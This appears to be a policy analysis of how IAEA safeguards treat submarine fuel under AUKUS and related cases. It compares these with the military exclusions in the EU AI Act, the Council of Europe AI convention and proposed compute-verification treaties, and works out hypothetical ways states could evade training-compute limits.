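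They are right that the treaty permits naval propulsion. Rockwood says its negotiators explicitly debated the question and decided not to prohibit it. The Secretariat says the restriction on military purposes in the IAEA's Statute covers assistance, such as nuclear material supplied through the IAEA, and that applying safeguards is not assistance. Critics have sometimes argued that the Statute forbids any help with a military purpose. But the Director General studied whether military uses were compatible with the Statute in the early 1980s and found no conflict, and the Board took note of the study. It would in any case be strange if the Statute stopped inspectors from checking that submarine fuel had not gone into bombs.

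The partners take the argument for confidentiality too far when they claim that China's repeated agenda item undermines every state's right to deal with the IAEA in confidence. Article 5 of the standard safeguards agreement does forbid the IAEA to publish what it learns from a state, and a navy could hardly discuss its reactors with the agency otherwise. But the Board can discuss whether storage is a peaceful activity, or what kinds of measurement an arrangement should include, without learning anything about Australia's reactors. At the 2024 workshop, Rauf asked the Secretariat for a generic report on procedures and safeguards objectives, and the next year some participants suggested that it write one from open sources. The partners have not explained what confidential information such a report would reveal.

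Australia also objects to a uniform model. Its ambassador, Ian Biggs, told the 2024 workshop that differences between naval programmes made a "one-size-fits-all" approach impractical. This is a fair point about equipment, since a seal on a welded reactor would not help safeguard a Korean fuel factory. It is less convincing about basic rules. Every state could accept, for example, that safeguards continue during storage, or that the IAEA measures the uranium before suspending safeguards, and then apply these rules in a way that suits its own programme.

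The safeguards system offers a precedent for a middle course. In the early 1980s, six countries with centrifuge technology worked out with the IAEA and Euratom how inspectors could check commercial enrichment plants without learning industrial secrets. Rockwood says the IAEA has used their approach ever since. Vilmos Cserveny, a former Assistant Director General, suggested in 2024 that the Director General's standing advisory group on safeguards could study submarine fuel, and that the Director General could share its advice with the Board. An expert group would give governments outside AUKUS something more concrete to judge than assurances, though the political disagreement would remain.

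After the November 2026 Board meeting, the US State Department repeated that the IAEA has established authority to negotiate Article 14 arrangements, VOA reported later that month. The European Union took a similar position on South Korea, praising the country's reporting and expecting any finished arrangement to go to the Board.

### What "appropriate action" commits the Board to

The Director General has promised to send each finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", a phrase from the 1978 exchange of letters with Australia. The Director General must therefore submit the arrangement, but the Board does not have to respond in any particular way. It could approve the arrangement, take note of it, ask for changes, refer it to a committee or fail to agree on any response.

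According to Rockwood, the committee that wrote INFCIRC/153 considered one proposal to require the Board's approval and another to require the Director General's. It rejected both because it did not want the IAEA to make a policy judgment about the military activity or to veto it. Australia could therefore argue that a vote on its arrangement would bring back the approval the committee had rejected.

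However, the drafters rejected requiring the Director General's approval for the same reason, and nobody concludes that he may not negotiate. They were concerned that the IAEA might block a submarine it disapproved of. An arrangement also contains reporting and verification terms. The adopted text requires "the Agency" to agree to these terms but doesn't specify who acts for it. The Board could reject weak terms without judging whether Australia should have submarines.

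Later sources disagree about whether the Board must approve an arrangement. Cserveny reads the 1978 letters as confirming that it must, while Rockwood reads them as promising only "appropriate action". Rockwood's reading is closer to the wording of the Director General's reply. But participants in China's 2025 workshop complained that the Secretariat had changed its description of the procedure. They quoted an earlier edition of the *Safeguards Glossary*, under which the Secretariat would submit an arrangement to the Board "for prior approval". The 2022 edition says only that the Secretariat will report the arrangement to the Board.

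If the quotation is accurate, the Secretariat dropped the reference to approval within about a year of the AUKUS announcement. Some governments would naturally find that suspicious. As participants also pointed out, the glossary has no legal force, so neither wording could create or abolish a duty to seek approval. At most, the change suggests that the Secretariat once expected the Board to have a larger role.

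The better basis for the Board's power is the IAEA's Statute, which authorises the Board to carry out the agency's functions. Suseanu acknowledged that the Director General implements safeguards agreements under the Board's authority. So although Article 14 does not expressly require a vote, the Board could apparently instruct the Director General not to accept particular terms. China claimed in its summary of the 2025 workshop that there was general agreement that the Board has the final decision. The AUKUS partners' own statements are also hard to reconcile with a purely passive role for the Board. Biggs said that Australia expected the Board to judge the arrangement "on its non-proliferation merits", which suggests that the Board could find it inadequate.

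How much this power matters depends on timing. If the Secretariat and Australia agreed on terms in March and the arrangement took effect immediately, the condition in the trilateral agreement could be satisfied then, and a power unit might be on its way before the Board discussed the arrangement in June. If the arrangement took effect only after the June meeting, the Board could still refuse it or send it back. The Director General's formula is consistent with either sequence. Australia and the Secretariat could remove much of the suspicion by agreeing in advance that the arrangement will not take effect until the Board has acted.

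The Board would need enough information to decide. Article 5 allows the Director General to give the Board specific details from a state, to the extent that the IAEA needs this to do its job. But those details would reach 35 governments, so Australia is unlikely to let the Board see anything that exposes a reactor's design. Some participants in the 2025 workshop proposed that the Board consider each arrangement as a whole and not renegotiate its parts. That seems sensible, provided the Director General can explain how inspectors will check the fuel and what they cannot check.

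The arrangement will also affect the IAEA's annual conclusion about South Korea. Each year since 2007, the IAEA has concluded that *all* nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. Once some of that material is in a warship, this will no longer be true, even if South Korea keeps every promise. Rockwood told the 2024 workshop that the wording could change, but that the IAEA must still draw its conclusion for the whole state, not just the civil part.

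The IAEA's conclusion for the nuclear-weapon states would be a poor model, since it stays true whatever happens to material after a state withdraws it from safeguards. Other governments would want the IAEA to state that the submarine fuel had not gone into weapons, and it could honestly do so only if the arrangement let inspectors check. The Board could therefore test any draft by asking what the IAEA would be able to conclude in a normal year with a submarine in service.

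### South Korea, Iran and the argument from precedent

AUKUS could influence other countries by making nuclear submarines seem more acceptable, or by giving them favourable terms to copy. South Korea may be an example of the first effect. In November 2025, the United States approved South Korea's nuclear submarine programme, and Rauf listed the country among those that might follow Australia. But it is hard to show that AUKUS was the cause. South Korea has its own reason to want submarines that can stay underwater for long periods, because North Korea is developing missiles it can launch from submarines. AUKUS may still have made it easier for the United States to approve the programme.

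South Korea has followed Australia's procedure by notifying the IAEA, beginning confidential talks and accepting regular reports to the Board, but it chose low-enriched uranium, which it will make into fuel itself. So the fear that Australia's example would spread weapon-grade naval fuel has not come true in the first case that could have tested it.

The terms of Australia's arrangement could still do harm if South Korea or another country copied them without the conditions that made them acceptable. Inspectors may not need to check fuel fabrication in Australia, because no fuel will be fabricated there. Omitting those checks in South Korea would leave out the stage where diversion might be easiest. Rockwood recommends that each arrangement state the conditions it depends on, such as an Additional Protocol in force and no enrichment or reprocessing. Another government could then claim the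 same terms only if it met those conditions.

Iran is a harder test because its officials were using naval reactors to justify enrichment well before AUKUS existed. The Tehran Times' *MP: Iran needs 90% uranium for maritime propellers* (2019) reported that President Hassan Rouhani ordered work on nuclear propulsion and a study of how to make the fuel in 2016, in response to an extension of American sanctions. It quoted Mojtaba Zonnour, who chaired the parliament's national security committee, as saying that ship propulsion needed uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Mehr News Agency's *Iran may increase uranium enrichment to much higher than 5% level* gave different figures, though both articles drew on an interview with Zonnour for the same Iranian news agency. It reported that submarines might need up to 60 per cent and that propulsion could require anything from 3.67 to above 90 per cent,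 depending on the design.

In June 2025 Hossein Abniki, a former official of Iran's atomic energy organisation, again defended 60 per cent enrichment as necessary for marine engines, mentioning commercial shipping (Baghishov, *Iran justifies diverse uranium enrichment in national interest*). The level is not absurd, since American and British submarines run on uranium enriched much further. But fuel for a merchant ship would stay under ordinary safeguards, so this argument could justify enrichment without removing the uranium from inspection.

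In November 2026, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, ruled out sending any enriched material abroad, saying Iran needed it to design nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to The Korea Times' *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026). The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities in June 2025. That stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, though it is unclear how much survived the attacks.

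Iranian officials were already promoting the idea in 2016, so it did not come from AUKUS, but AUKUS may have made it harder to dismiss. Before AUKUS, other governments could reply that no non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT ran submarines on highly enriched uranium. Once Australia does, they will have to explain why Iran may not. They can point out that Australia will receive sealed reactors and has no enrichment plant, whereas Iran would keep a stock of uranium it had enriched itself.

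Ordinary safeguards continue to apply to Iran's uranium until it has an arrangement with the IAEA, whatever it says about submarines. As of May 2024, it had never formally asked for one, according to Rockwood. If it did ask, the IAEA would have a good reason to refuse to suspend safeguards, because inspectors have been unable to verify the highly enriched uranium Iran declared. They could not track how much had gone into a submarine, or how much should come back, without first knowing how much there was.

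That would be a better general rule than a judgment about which governments are trustworthy. At the November 2026 Board meeting, the American ambassador stressed South Korea's good record and its Additional Protocol. If the IAEA strictly required any state seeking an arrangement to have an Additional Protocol and no enrichment, Iran would fail, but so would Brazil. Requiring inspectors to first verify all the material a state has declared would exclude Iran but not Brazil, where the IAEA can still do this.

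Iran also poses a problem for both sides' positions on approval. If member states had to reach a consensus first, as China proposes, Iran could block Australia's arrangement and the United States could block Iran's. If the Secretariat could settle an arrangement in confidence and only inform the Board, Iran would be entitled to the same treatment, and the United States would surely want the Board to be able to refuse.

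## Military exclusions in AI law and in proposed AI agreements

Australia and South Korea must reach an arrangement with the IAEA before their submarine fuel can leave ordinary safeguards. Two European instruments on AI also exclude military activity, but they don't require an arrangement or notice. The best-known proposals for an AI agreement based on nuclear verification say little about military projects, and some would probably exempt them by default.

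### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's main law on AI. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of entity, including private contractors as well as armies.

The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its capabilities. If a company sells the same image-analysis software to a port authority and a navy, the Act covers only the port authority's copy. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, a system originally marketed for civilian use should also fall outside the Act's scope when someone uses it for military purposes, whether or not they modify it first.

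Article 2(3) does not specify who decides whether a purpose is military. In practice, the navy and its supplier would make the first judgement. The article does not require them to notify a regulator, report how many copies the navy has, or promise anything about how it will use them.

A government's label may not always be final, because EU courts can interpret the Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that other laws might limit the exception, and that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. For example, police use of face recognition to look for a suspected terrorist could count as either. But courts can only rule on cases that someone brings, and people are unlikely to challenge a system they don't know about.

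*Recital 24* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also gives reasons for the exclusion. It cites the EU treaty article that leaves national security to the member states, and adds that defence policy is subject to public international law. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, but the stated aim was to simplify how the rules are implemented.

### The Council of Europe's convention

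The first broad treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. States outside Europe can also join. Article 3 contains three exclusions, two of which concern security.

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to. The exclusion comes with an "understanding" that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions.

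Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This exclusion is unconditional and automatic. An intelligence agency that searches phone records with AI is therefore still subject to the understanding in Article 3(2), while an air force that selects targets with AI has no obligations under the Convention, though the laws of war still bind it. The European Commission (2025) explains that the defence exclusion follows the Council of Europe's own Statute. The drafters therefore had little choice, but the result is that the EU law refers to international law for defence, and the treaty excludes defence too.

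The third exclusion, in Article 3(3), covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even a civilian training run may therefore be outside the Convention until the model is available for use. IAEA safeguards, by contrast, start before any uranium arrives at a plant.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies to any type of entity. The term fits Article 3(4) better, because Article 3(2) has a condition. But that condition mostly repeats duties the parties already had, and no government has to confirm that a particular system meets it.

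The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) requires each party to report within two years, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the Convention to public authorities and private companies. That wording would not require a government to list the activities it had excluded from the Convention.

### How the exclusions compare with paragraph 14

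| | Paragraph 14 | AI Act, Article 2(3) | Convention, Article 3(2) | Convention, Article 3(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is left out | Nuclear material in a permitted military activity | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | AI activities related to national security interests | Matters relating to national defence |
| Who decides | The state, but the IAEA must agree to the arrangement | Nobody named | In effect, the party | Nobody named |
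| Notice | Required | None | None | None |
| Quantity | Total quantity and composition | None | None | None |
| Assurance | No nuclear explosives and no breach of a peaceful-use promise | None | A general understanding about international law and democracy | None |

The comparison is a little unfair to the two AI instruments. Paragraph 14 can require a state to report quantities because the state already keeps accounts of its uranium. Neither AI exclusion removes anything from such an account, so there is no similar quantity to report. The Convention is also a human rights treaty, not an arms control agreement. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), it focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

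The two instruments also don't ban any military AI, so their exclusions cannot hide a breach of such a ban. In this respect they resemble the American national security exclusion more than paragraph 14. But even the United States must give notice when it withdraws material from a facility that the IAEA has selected. A European defence ministry does not have to give notice under either text when it moves a civilian AI system to military use.

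### Proposals based on nuclear verification

Researchers have proposed stricter international agreements, mostly aimed at the training of the largest AI models. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers how states could verify rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. Mechanisms built into the chips would provide evidence of how the chips had been used, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the owner claimed and that nobody had tampered with the mechanisms. Baker roughly estimates that, if the rules covered only compute-intensive work in data centres, inspections would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, or less.

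Baker gives two sample rules, without endorsing either. One would stop the training of a large model once its offensive cyber capabilities reached a set level. The other would require developers of large models for autonomous weapons to use training measures that reduce unintended behaviour. The first would have little effect if it exempted military cyber units, which have the most reason to want such a model, and an inspectorate could not verify the second if military training runs were exempt. Both rules therefore depend on an agreement that covers some military work.

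Besides the IAEA, Baker examines the treaties that limited American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear weapons. Under some of them, each side declared its weapons and let the other inspect them. He answers the objection that governments would not reveal where their data centres are by saying that the two superpowers agreed to disclose even the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But each superpower got the same information from the other in return. A government might be less willing to give the location of a military data centre to an international agency with many members, some of which have no comparable secrets to offer. Baker himself thinks states are likely to accept a smaller burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while AI security remains a low priority.

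Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare five sets of arrangements on technologies with civilian and military uses. Three of them deal directly with weapons:

- The START treaties reduced American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Under the first, each side could make short-notice inspections of suspect activities and keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock.
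- The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all its members. It still permits the use of toxic chemicals in medicine and research, and even some military uses that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
- The Biological Weapons Convention also bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme until defectors exposed it.

The other two are the IAEA and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which promotes transparency in exports of arms and dual-use technology. Of the five, only the IAEA's safeguards depend on separating peaceful from military activity. According to the paper, the IAEA was founded to promote peaceful nuclear energy and "limit its use for military purposes". This is a fair description of the agency's Statute, but safeguards do not stop military use in general, and someone drafting an AI treaty could easily read the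 description as saying they do.

Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more transparency where they see more danger. The START inspections support this, since the most dangerous weapons received some of the most intrusive inspections. But such access can be fragile. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START, the most recent of the treaties, the following February. New START expired in February 2026. The paper recommends further work on verification, powers, governance, expertise and non-compliance, but not on the treatment of military AI.

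### An IAEA and an NPT for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most detailed of these plans. National governments would first regulate training runs above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Belfield takes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard. An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national rules and monitor compliance with them. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to states the agency had not found compliant.

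The agency would monitor training runs, data centres and chips. Its auditors could send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. A registry would record each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Auditors could check a chip's location by timing its replies, because a signal from a smuggled chip would have further to travel.

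Belfield does not say whether any of this would apply to a defence ministry. He models the agency's mandate on the IAEA Statute, which has a rule against assisting military purposes. In his version for AI, the agency would ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI "in an unsafe or insecure manner". This mandate omits the word "military", so the agency would have no duty to oppose military use and no stated reason to exempt it.

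The change makes some sense if the aim is to prevent accidents and theft, because a military model can be as dangerous as a commercial one. The distinction between peaceful and military use, which limits IAEA safeguards, is irrelevant to that aim. The chip registry would also be useful, because if it covered every advanced chip, other governments would know how many an army had bought, even if they never learned what it did with them. Armed forces would find other parts of the plan much harder to accept. Some chips might need continuing approval from another party to keep working, and a general would not want a foreign government to be able to switch off a military computer.

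The largest training runs might eventually move to a joint project led by the United States with its allies and leading companies. Belfield compares this to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, so he evidently does not expect a purely civilian project. He suggests that the AI agency could oversee the project, which could become the main site for arms control inspections. This would give a rival some reassurance, since the allies would struggle to hide a second project of similar size. But China would probably not belong to the agency in his plan, and would see only redacted results that the allies chose to share. This arrangement is closer to the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers than to safeguards on states obliged to accept inspection.

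### Objections to an IAEA for AI

A common objection to comparing AI with nuclear energy is that governments agreed on the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will supply evidence about other risks. This is only a partial answer, because he admits that scientists do not agree on the risks of future models. Governments that agree AI matters for national security may also decide to keep their own military systems secret.

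Critics also object that AI is software, which a state can copy and hide far more easily than uranium. Belfield accepts this about a finished model but not about training. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Another 10,000-fold increase by 2030 would need tens of millions of high-end chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Few factories make these chips, and many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the main nuclear export control list.

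This is a good reply as long as the best models need enormous data centres. Belfield says his plans would be much less attractive if developers could train with far less computing power or spread a training run over many sites. The reply also doesn't address what happens to a model after training. A company could train a model under full inspection, and an army could then copy it onto a secret network. Belfield would have inspectors monitor the organisations that receive the joint project's model, to prevent copying and some kinds of further training, but inspectors could not monitor an exempt army in this way.

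Belfield answers the last of the three, that the IAEA itself has failed, by saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful. Baker's review gives more qualified support. Safeguards that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, although the weapons programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. The stronger system, with the Additional Protocol, has had no known major failure. But Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems, and an undetected violation would not be counted. The record is encouraging about undeclared civilian sites but offers little evidence about military exclusions, because no state has yet used paragraph 14.

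Belfield acknowledges further problems with an NPT for AI. It would reward smuggling, China could see it as hostile, and it might look like another unfair division between countries that are allowed a powerful technology and countries that are not. He points out that American export controls already create most of these problems, and that his agreement would at least let an excluded country regain access by complying. That is a fair answer to the charge that the agreement would make things worse, but a country that could not buy chips for its hospitals would have reason to complain if its suppliers' armed forces were entirely exempt from inspection.

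Whether an agreement covers military AI may depend more on what it monitors than on any of these arguments. Belfield discusses a rival proposal for an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as international aviation and shipping bodies do. It would check whether a country had adequate AI laws and enforced them. A country whose laws excluded military AI, as the EU AI Act does, could therefore be certified while its military AI remained outside the rules. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres directly, which makes this less likely. But he would base its standards on the same national laws, so the agency would probably also leave out military projects unless the agreement expressly included them.

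## What a nuclear-style exclusion would permit in an AI agreement

Belfield's plan for an AI agency leaves open whether inspectors could enter a military data centre. Negotiators settling this might well borrow a clause from nuclear safeguards. The hypothetical agreement used here shows what each clause would allow.

Suppose the agreement bans any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Members declare their data centres and the advanced AI chips inside, and an international agency inspects them. The 10²⁶ limit is within the range of real proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, and the four that specify a ceiling set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

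The agreement's limit applies to armed forces too, but they may use AI for other purposes, such as translating intercepted messages or planning supply routes. Any military exclusion could therefore hide a breach. The nuclear-weapon states' exclusions don't raise this problem, because those states may lawfully have nuclear weapons.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any place with enough computing capacity to break an agreement must be under some form of control. They divide the work into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, keeping track of new chips and finding hidden ones. Under a military exclusion, there would also be chips that the agency knows about but may not monitor.

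### Listing data centres and removing them

The first clause copies the voluntary offers:

> Each party shall list its civil data centres for inspection. It may remove a data centre from the list at any time by notifying the agency.

Suppose a state has twelve large data centres and lists nine. The agency is short of inspectors and selects three of those. The state can run whatever it likes in the three unlisted centres, and it will probably face no visits at the six unselected ones. It can also remove one of the selected centres, which has 100,000 chips, from the list.

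Inspectors would know when a data centre left the list and how many chips it held on their last visit. The agreement would give them no information about unlisted data centres, although satellite images might.

A state could cheat by starting a forbidden training run under inspection and finishing it after removing the data centre from the list. For example, a company trains a model in the selected data centre and stops at 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which inspectors confirm is within the limit. The government then takes the data centre off the list and continues training from the saved model. With 100,000 chips, it would need about six days to reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the limit. It returns the data centre to the list a fortnight later with every chip in place.

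The agency could truthfully report that all the chips in selected data centres had stayed in permitted use or had left inspection as the agreement allows, no matter how many had left. The IAEA's yearly conclusion about the nuclear-weapon states has the same weakness.

### Refusing access without a reason

The second clause copies the American national security exclusion, as the US government interprets it:

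> Nothing in this agreement gives the agency access to activities of direct national security significance. Each party decides which activities these are.

Under this clause, the state declares most of its data centres but can refuse entry to any of them. It can also leave a building out of its declaration, or admit inspectors but forbid them from installing a power meter.

Even after a refusal, inspectors could estimate from outside how many chips a data centre could power. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip researchers often use as a yardstick, draws about 100 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts if the owner does not try to hide them, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. But inspectors couldn't tell whether the chips were translating messages or training a forbidden model.

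The timing of a refusal could still reveal cheating. If a state admitted inspectors every month for two years and then turned them away for three months, other governments would suspect a training run. A careful cheat would therefore refuse several visits a year from the start, even when it had nothing to hide. An honest state with cautious officials might do the same, so a pattern of refusals would be weak evidence of cheating.

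The agreement could attach a consequence to refusals. A rule modelled on paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 would let the agency report that it could not verify compliance at a particular data centre, without accusing the state of a breach. But if the clause makes every refusal lawful, the state will object to any penalty for exercising its right to refuse. Negotiators would have to state in the agreement that even a lawful refusal leaves compliance unverified.

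### Withdrawing chips for a military use

The third clause copies paragraph 14:

> A party may withdraw chips from inspection for a permitted military use. It shall first agree with the agency on the number and type of chips and the period of withdrawal. It shall promise not to exceed the training limit. It shall report the total while the chips are withdrawn, and then return them to inspection.

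Suppose a state asks to withdraw 100,000 chips from inspection for 90 days to run a translation system for its army. The agency may reject the terms of the withdrawal, but it may not reject the use of the chips for translation. Inspectors record the serial numbers and leave, then return on day 90 to count the chips.

The agency learns more under this clause than under the other two. It knows how many chips the state withdrew, how fast they are and how long they were away, and it can confirm that the same chips came back. That check is easier than it is for bulk uranium, some of which can get stuck in pipes.

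But counting the chips would not reveal cheating. The state could run the translation system on 10,000 chips and train a forbidden model on the other 90,000. It would then copy the model to a secret network, erase the chips' memory and return them on time. Inspectors would account for every chip but have no evidence that the state had broken its promise.

An AI agreement would also need to define "permitted military use." Paragraph 14 works without a definition because few military uses of nuclear material besides naval propulsion are both lawful and plausible. But an army could use AI for almost anything, so without a definition, a state could withdraw chips for ordinary office work such as payroll.

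### How much training the figures would allow

The reported number of chips and days does set an upper limit on hidden training. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and training achieves 40 per cent of that, the sum is:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds = about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is three times the limit in the invented agreement. The state would reach the limit after 29 days. Other withdrawals would give different totals:

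| Chips | Days | Possible training | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 90 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.1 |
| 32,000 | 90 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 365 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 13 |

The 40 per cent figure is an assumption about how much of their capacity the chips use, since they spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Inspectors could not observe this during the withdrawal, so a cautious agency would assume 100 per cent, which would bring the 90-day total to 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The state must also report the type of chip, because newer ones can be several times faster. Inspectors would then know that the withdrawn chips could not have completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, but they would not know whether the chips had trained anything at all.

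This total is harder to compare with today's largest model. In September 2024, Belfield put the largest training run at about 10²⁶ FLOP, so the hidden run would have been three times as large as any known model then. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued from Belfield's figure, the largest run would now be around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the hidden run would be roughly a seventh of that. The 2 × 10²⁷ figure is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any actual model.

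The hidden run could be dangerous even if it were well below the largest. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so a model trained with 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP should be more capable each year. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt to AI development would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power. A military laboratory exempt from inspection could use its chips for research that made the agreed limit less effective.

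Negotiators could cap the number of chips and days low enough to rule out a breach. At full speed, a run takes about 1.16 million chip-days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the state could withdraw 100,000 chips for eleven days, or 12,800 chips for 90, and stay below that threshold. The cap would have to cover all withdrawals together. Otherwise, the state could save its unfinished model at the end of one withdrawal and resume training in the next.

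An army would probably reject a cap that low. Spread over a year, it would allow about 3,200 chips, and a large army might want many times that just to run models for its staff. A higher cap would give inspectors little reassurance. Excluding naval fuel also gives them little reassurance, since one highly enriched core can contain more than twenty significant quantities, but they can later measure the fuel that comes back.

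The calculation also assumes that the state has no other chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. They conclude that a state could conceivably hide a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

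An exempt military site would be a good place to hide smuggled chips, because its power use and cooling would already have an official explanation and inspectors could not enter to count the chips. If the state added 100,000 smuggled chips to the 100,000 it had declared, it could double its hidden training. The arrangement would therefore need to limit the site's power supply or let inspectors count every chip there, not just the declared ones.

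### Where chips differ from uranium

A naval reactor uses up part of its fuel, so inspectors can check the returned fuel against the reactor's expected consumption. Computing leaves no spent material, so a chip returned after 90 days looks much the same whether it trained a model, translated messages or sat idle.

Computing done under the exclusion leaves records, such as logs, saved models and electricity bills, but the state controls them. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters that track arithmetic operations. However, Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and operators can access them through the chip's firmware, so a government might alter them. Inspectors would need to gather reliable evidence while the chips were running, but the exclusion would keep inspectors away during that time.

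A military exclusion would be less risky for chips than for uranium in one respect. A state that diverts 25 kg of uranium-235 can store it for decades, but a state that diverts chips cannot store their unused computing time. Once the chips are back under inspection, the state can no longer use them to continue a forbidden training run, although it can keep the model it has already trained.

The second difference is that anyone with access to a trained model can copy it, because the model consists of its weights, the numbers that the training run produced. Requiring the return of submarine fuel makes sense because the fuel can be in only one place, but a state that returned a model to inspection could keep an identical copy.

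Even a short exemption would be useful to an army, which could copy a civilian model onto an exempt network and adapt it for cyberattacks overnight. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. For a model at the limit, that would be at most 10²⁴ FLOP, or about seven hours on 100,000 chips. If the agreement counted only large training runs, adapting a copy in this way might not even be a breach.

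A state could also use an exempt site to improve its civilian models. It could train a model there that exceeds the agreement's limit, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model in a civilian data centre, a technique called distillation. Inspectors would find the second training run within the limit, even though its results depended on a model that exceeded it.

The third difference is that the state can use the same chips, in the same building, for permitted and forbidden work. Submarine fuel needs slow processing before it can go into a bomb, which gives inspectors some time to notice. A data centre can switch from translation to training in seconds, so the warning time is only the length of the training run. In the example that is 29 days, and inspectors who visit monthly could arrive after the state had reached the limit.

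### If every leading state claimed the exemption

The NPT's cut-off date keeps the number of nuclear-weapon states at five. An AI agreement has no obvious equivalent. If it gave special status to states that had already trained a model above the limit, governments would have a reason to train one before the cut-off date. If it let states decide for themselves whether they qualified, every country with a large AI industry might claim the status.

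Wasil and colleagues find that security agreements often give extra power to technologically advanced states, such as the seats reserved for them on the IAEA's Board. The practical argument for doing this in an AI agreement is that the leading AI states may otherwise refuse to join, and an agreement they join on lenient terms could still give other countries some information. The NPT might never have come into force if it had required the nuclear powers to disarm first.

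But an AI agreement would have a different aim from the NPT. The NPT was largely meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, which it could do while five countries kept theirs. A limit on the largest training runs would mainly restrain the few states that can carry them out. If those states were all exempt, inspectors would check only countries that lacked the chips to break the limit.

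A withdrawal clause modelled on paragraph 14 would avoid this problem because every member could use it on the same terms. It would still favour states with many chips, which could withdraw more of them. A common cap on withdrawals would reduce this advantage, though the leading states would surely resist it.

### Sealed hardware and smaller clusters

Several technical measures could give inspectors some of the evidence they would lose under an exclusion. Ansari rates twenty such measures by how close they are to use, with "near-term" meaning that a measure needs engineering work but no basic research.

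| Measure | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection; rough power monitoring | Usable now |
| Classifying what chips are doing | Usable now with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| Chip registry; location checks by software | Near-term |
| Limits on cluster size through external equipment | Near-term |
| Operation counters in chips; sealed monitoring processors; proof of training | Needs research and development |
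| Communication limits built into chips | Speculative |

Australia's submarine reactors will arrive welded shut, so inspectors can treat each one as a single item. The closest equivalent for AI would be a chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that records what the chip does. If someone forced the enclosure open, the second processor would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip.

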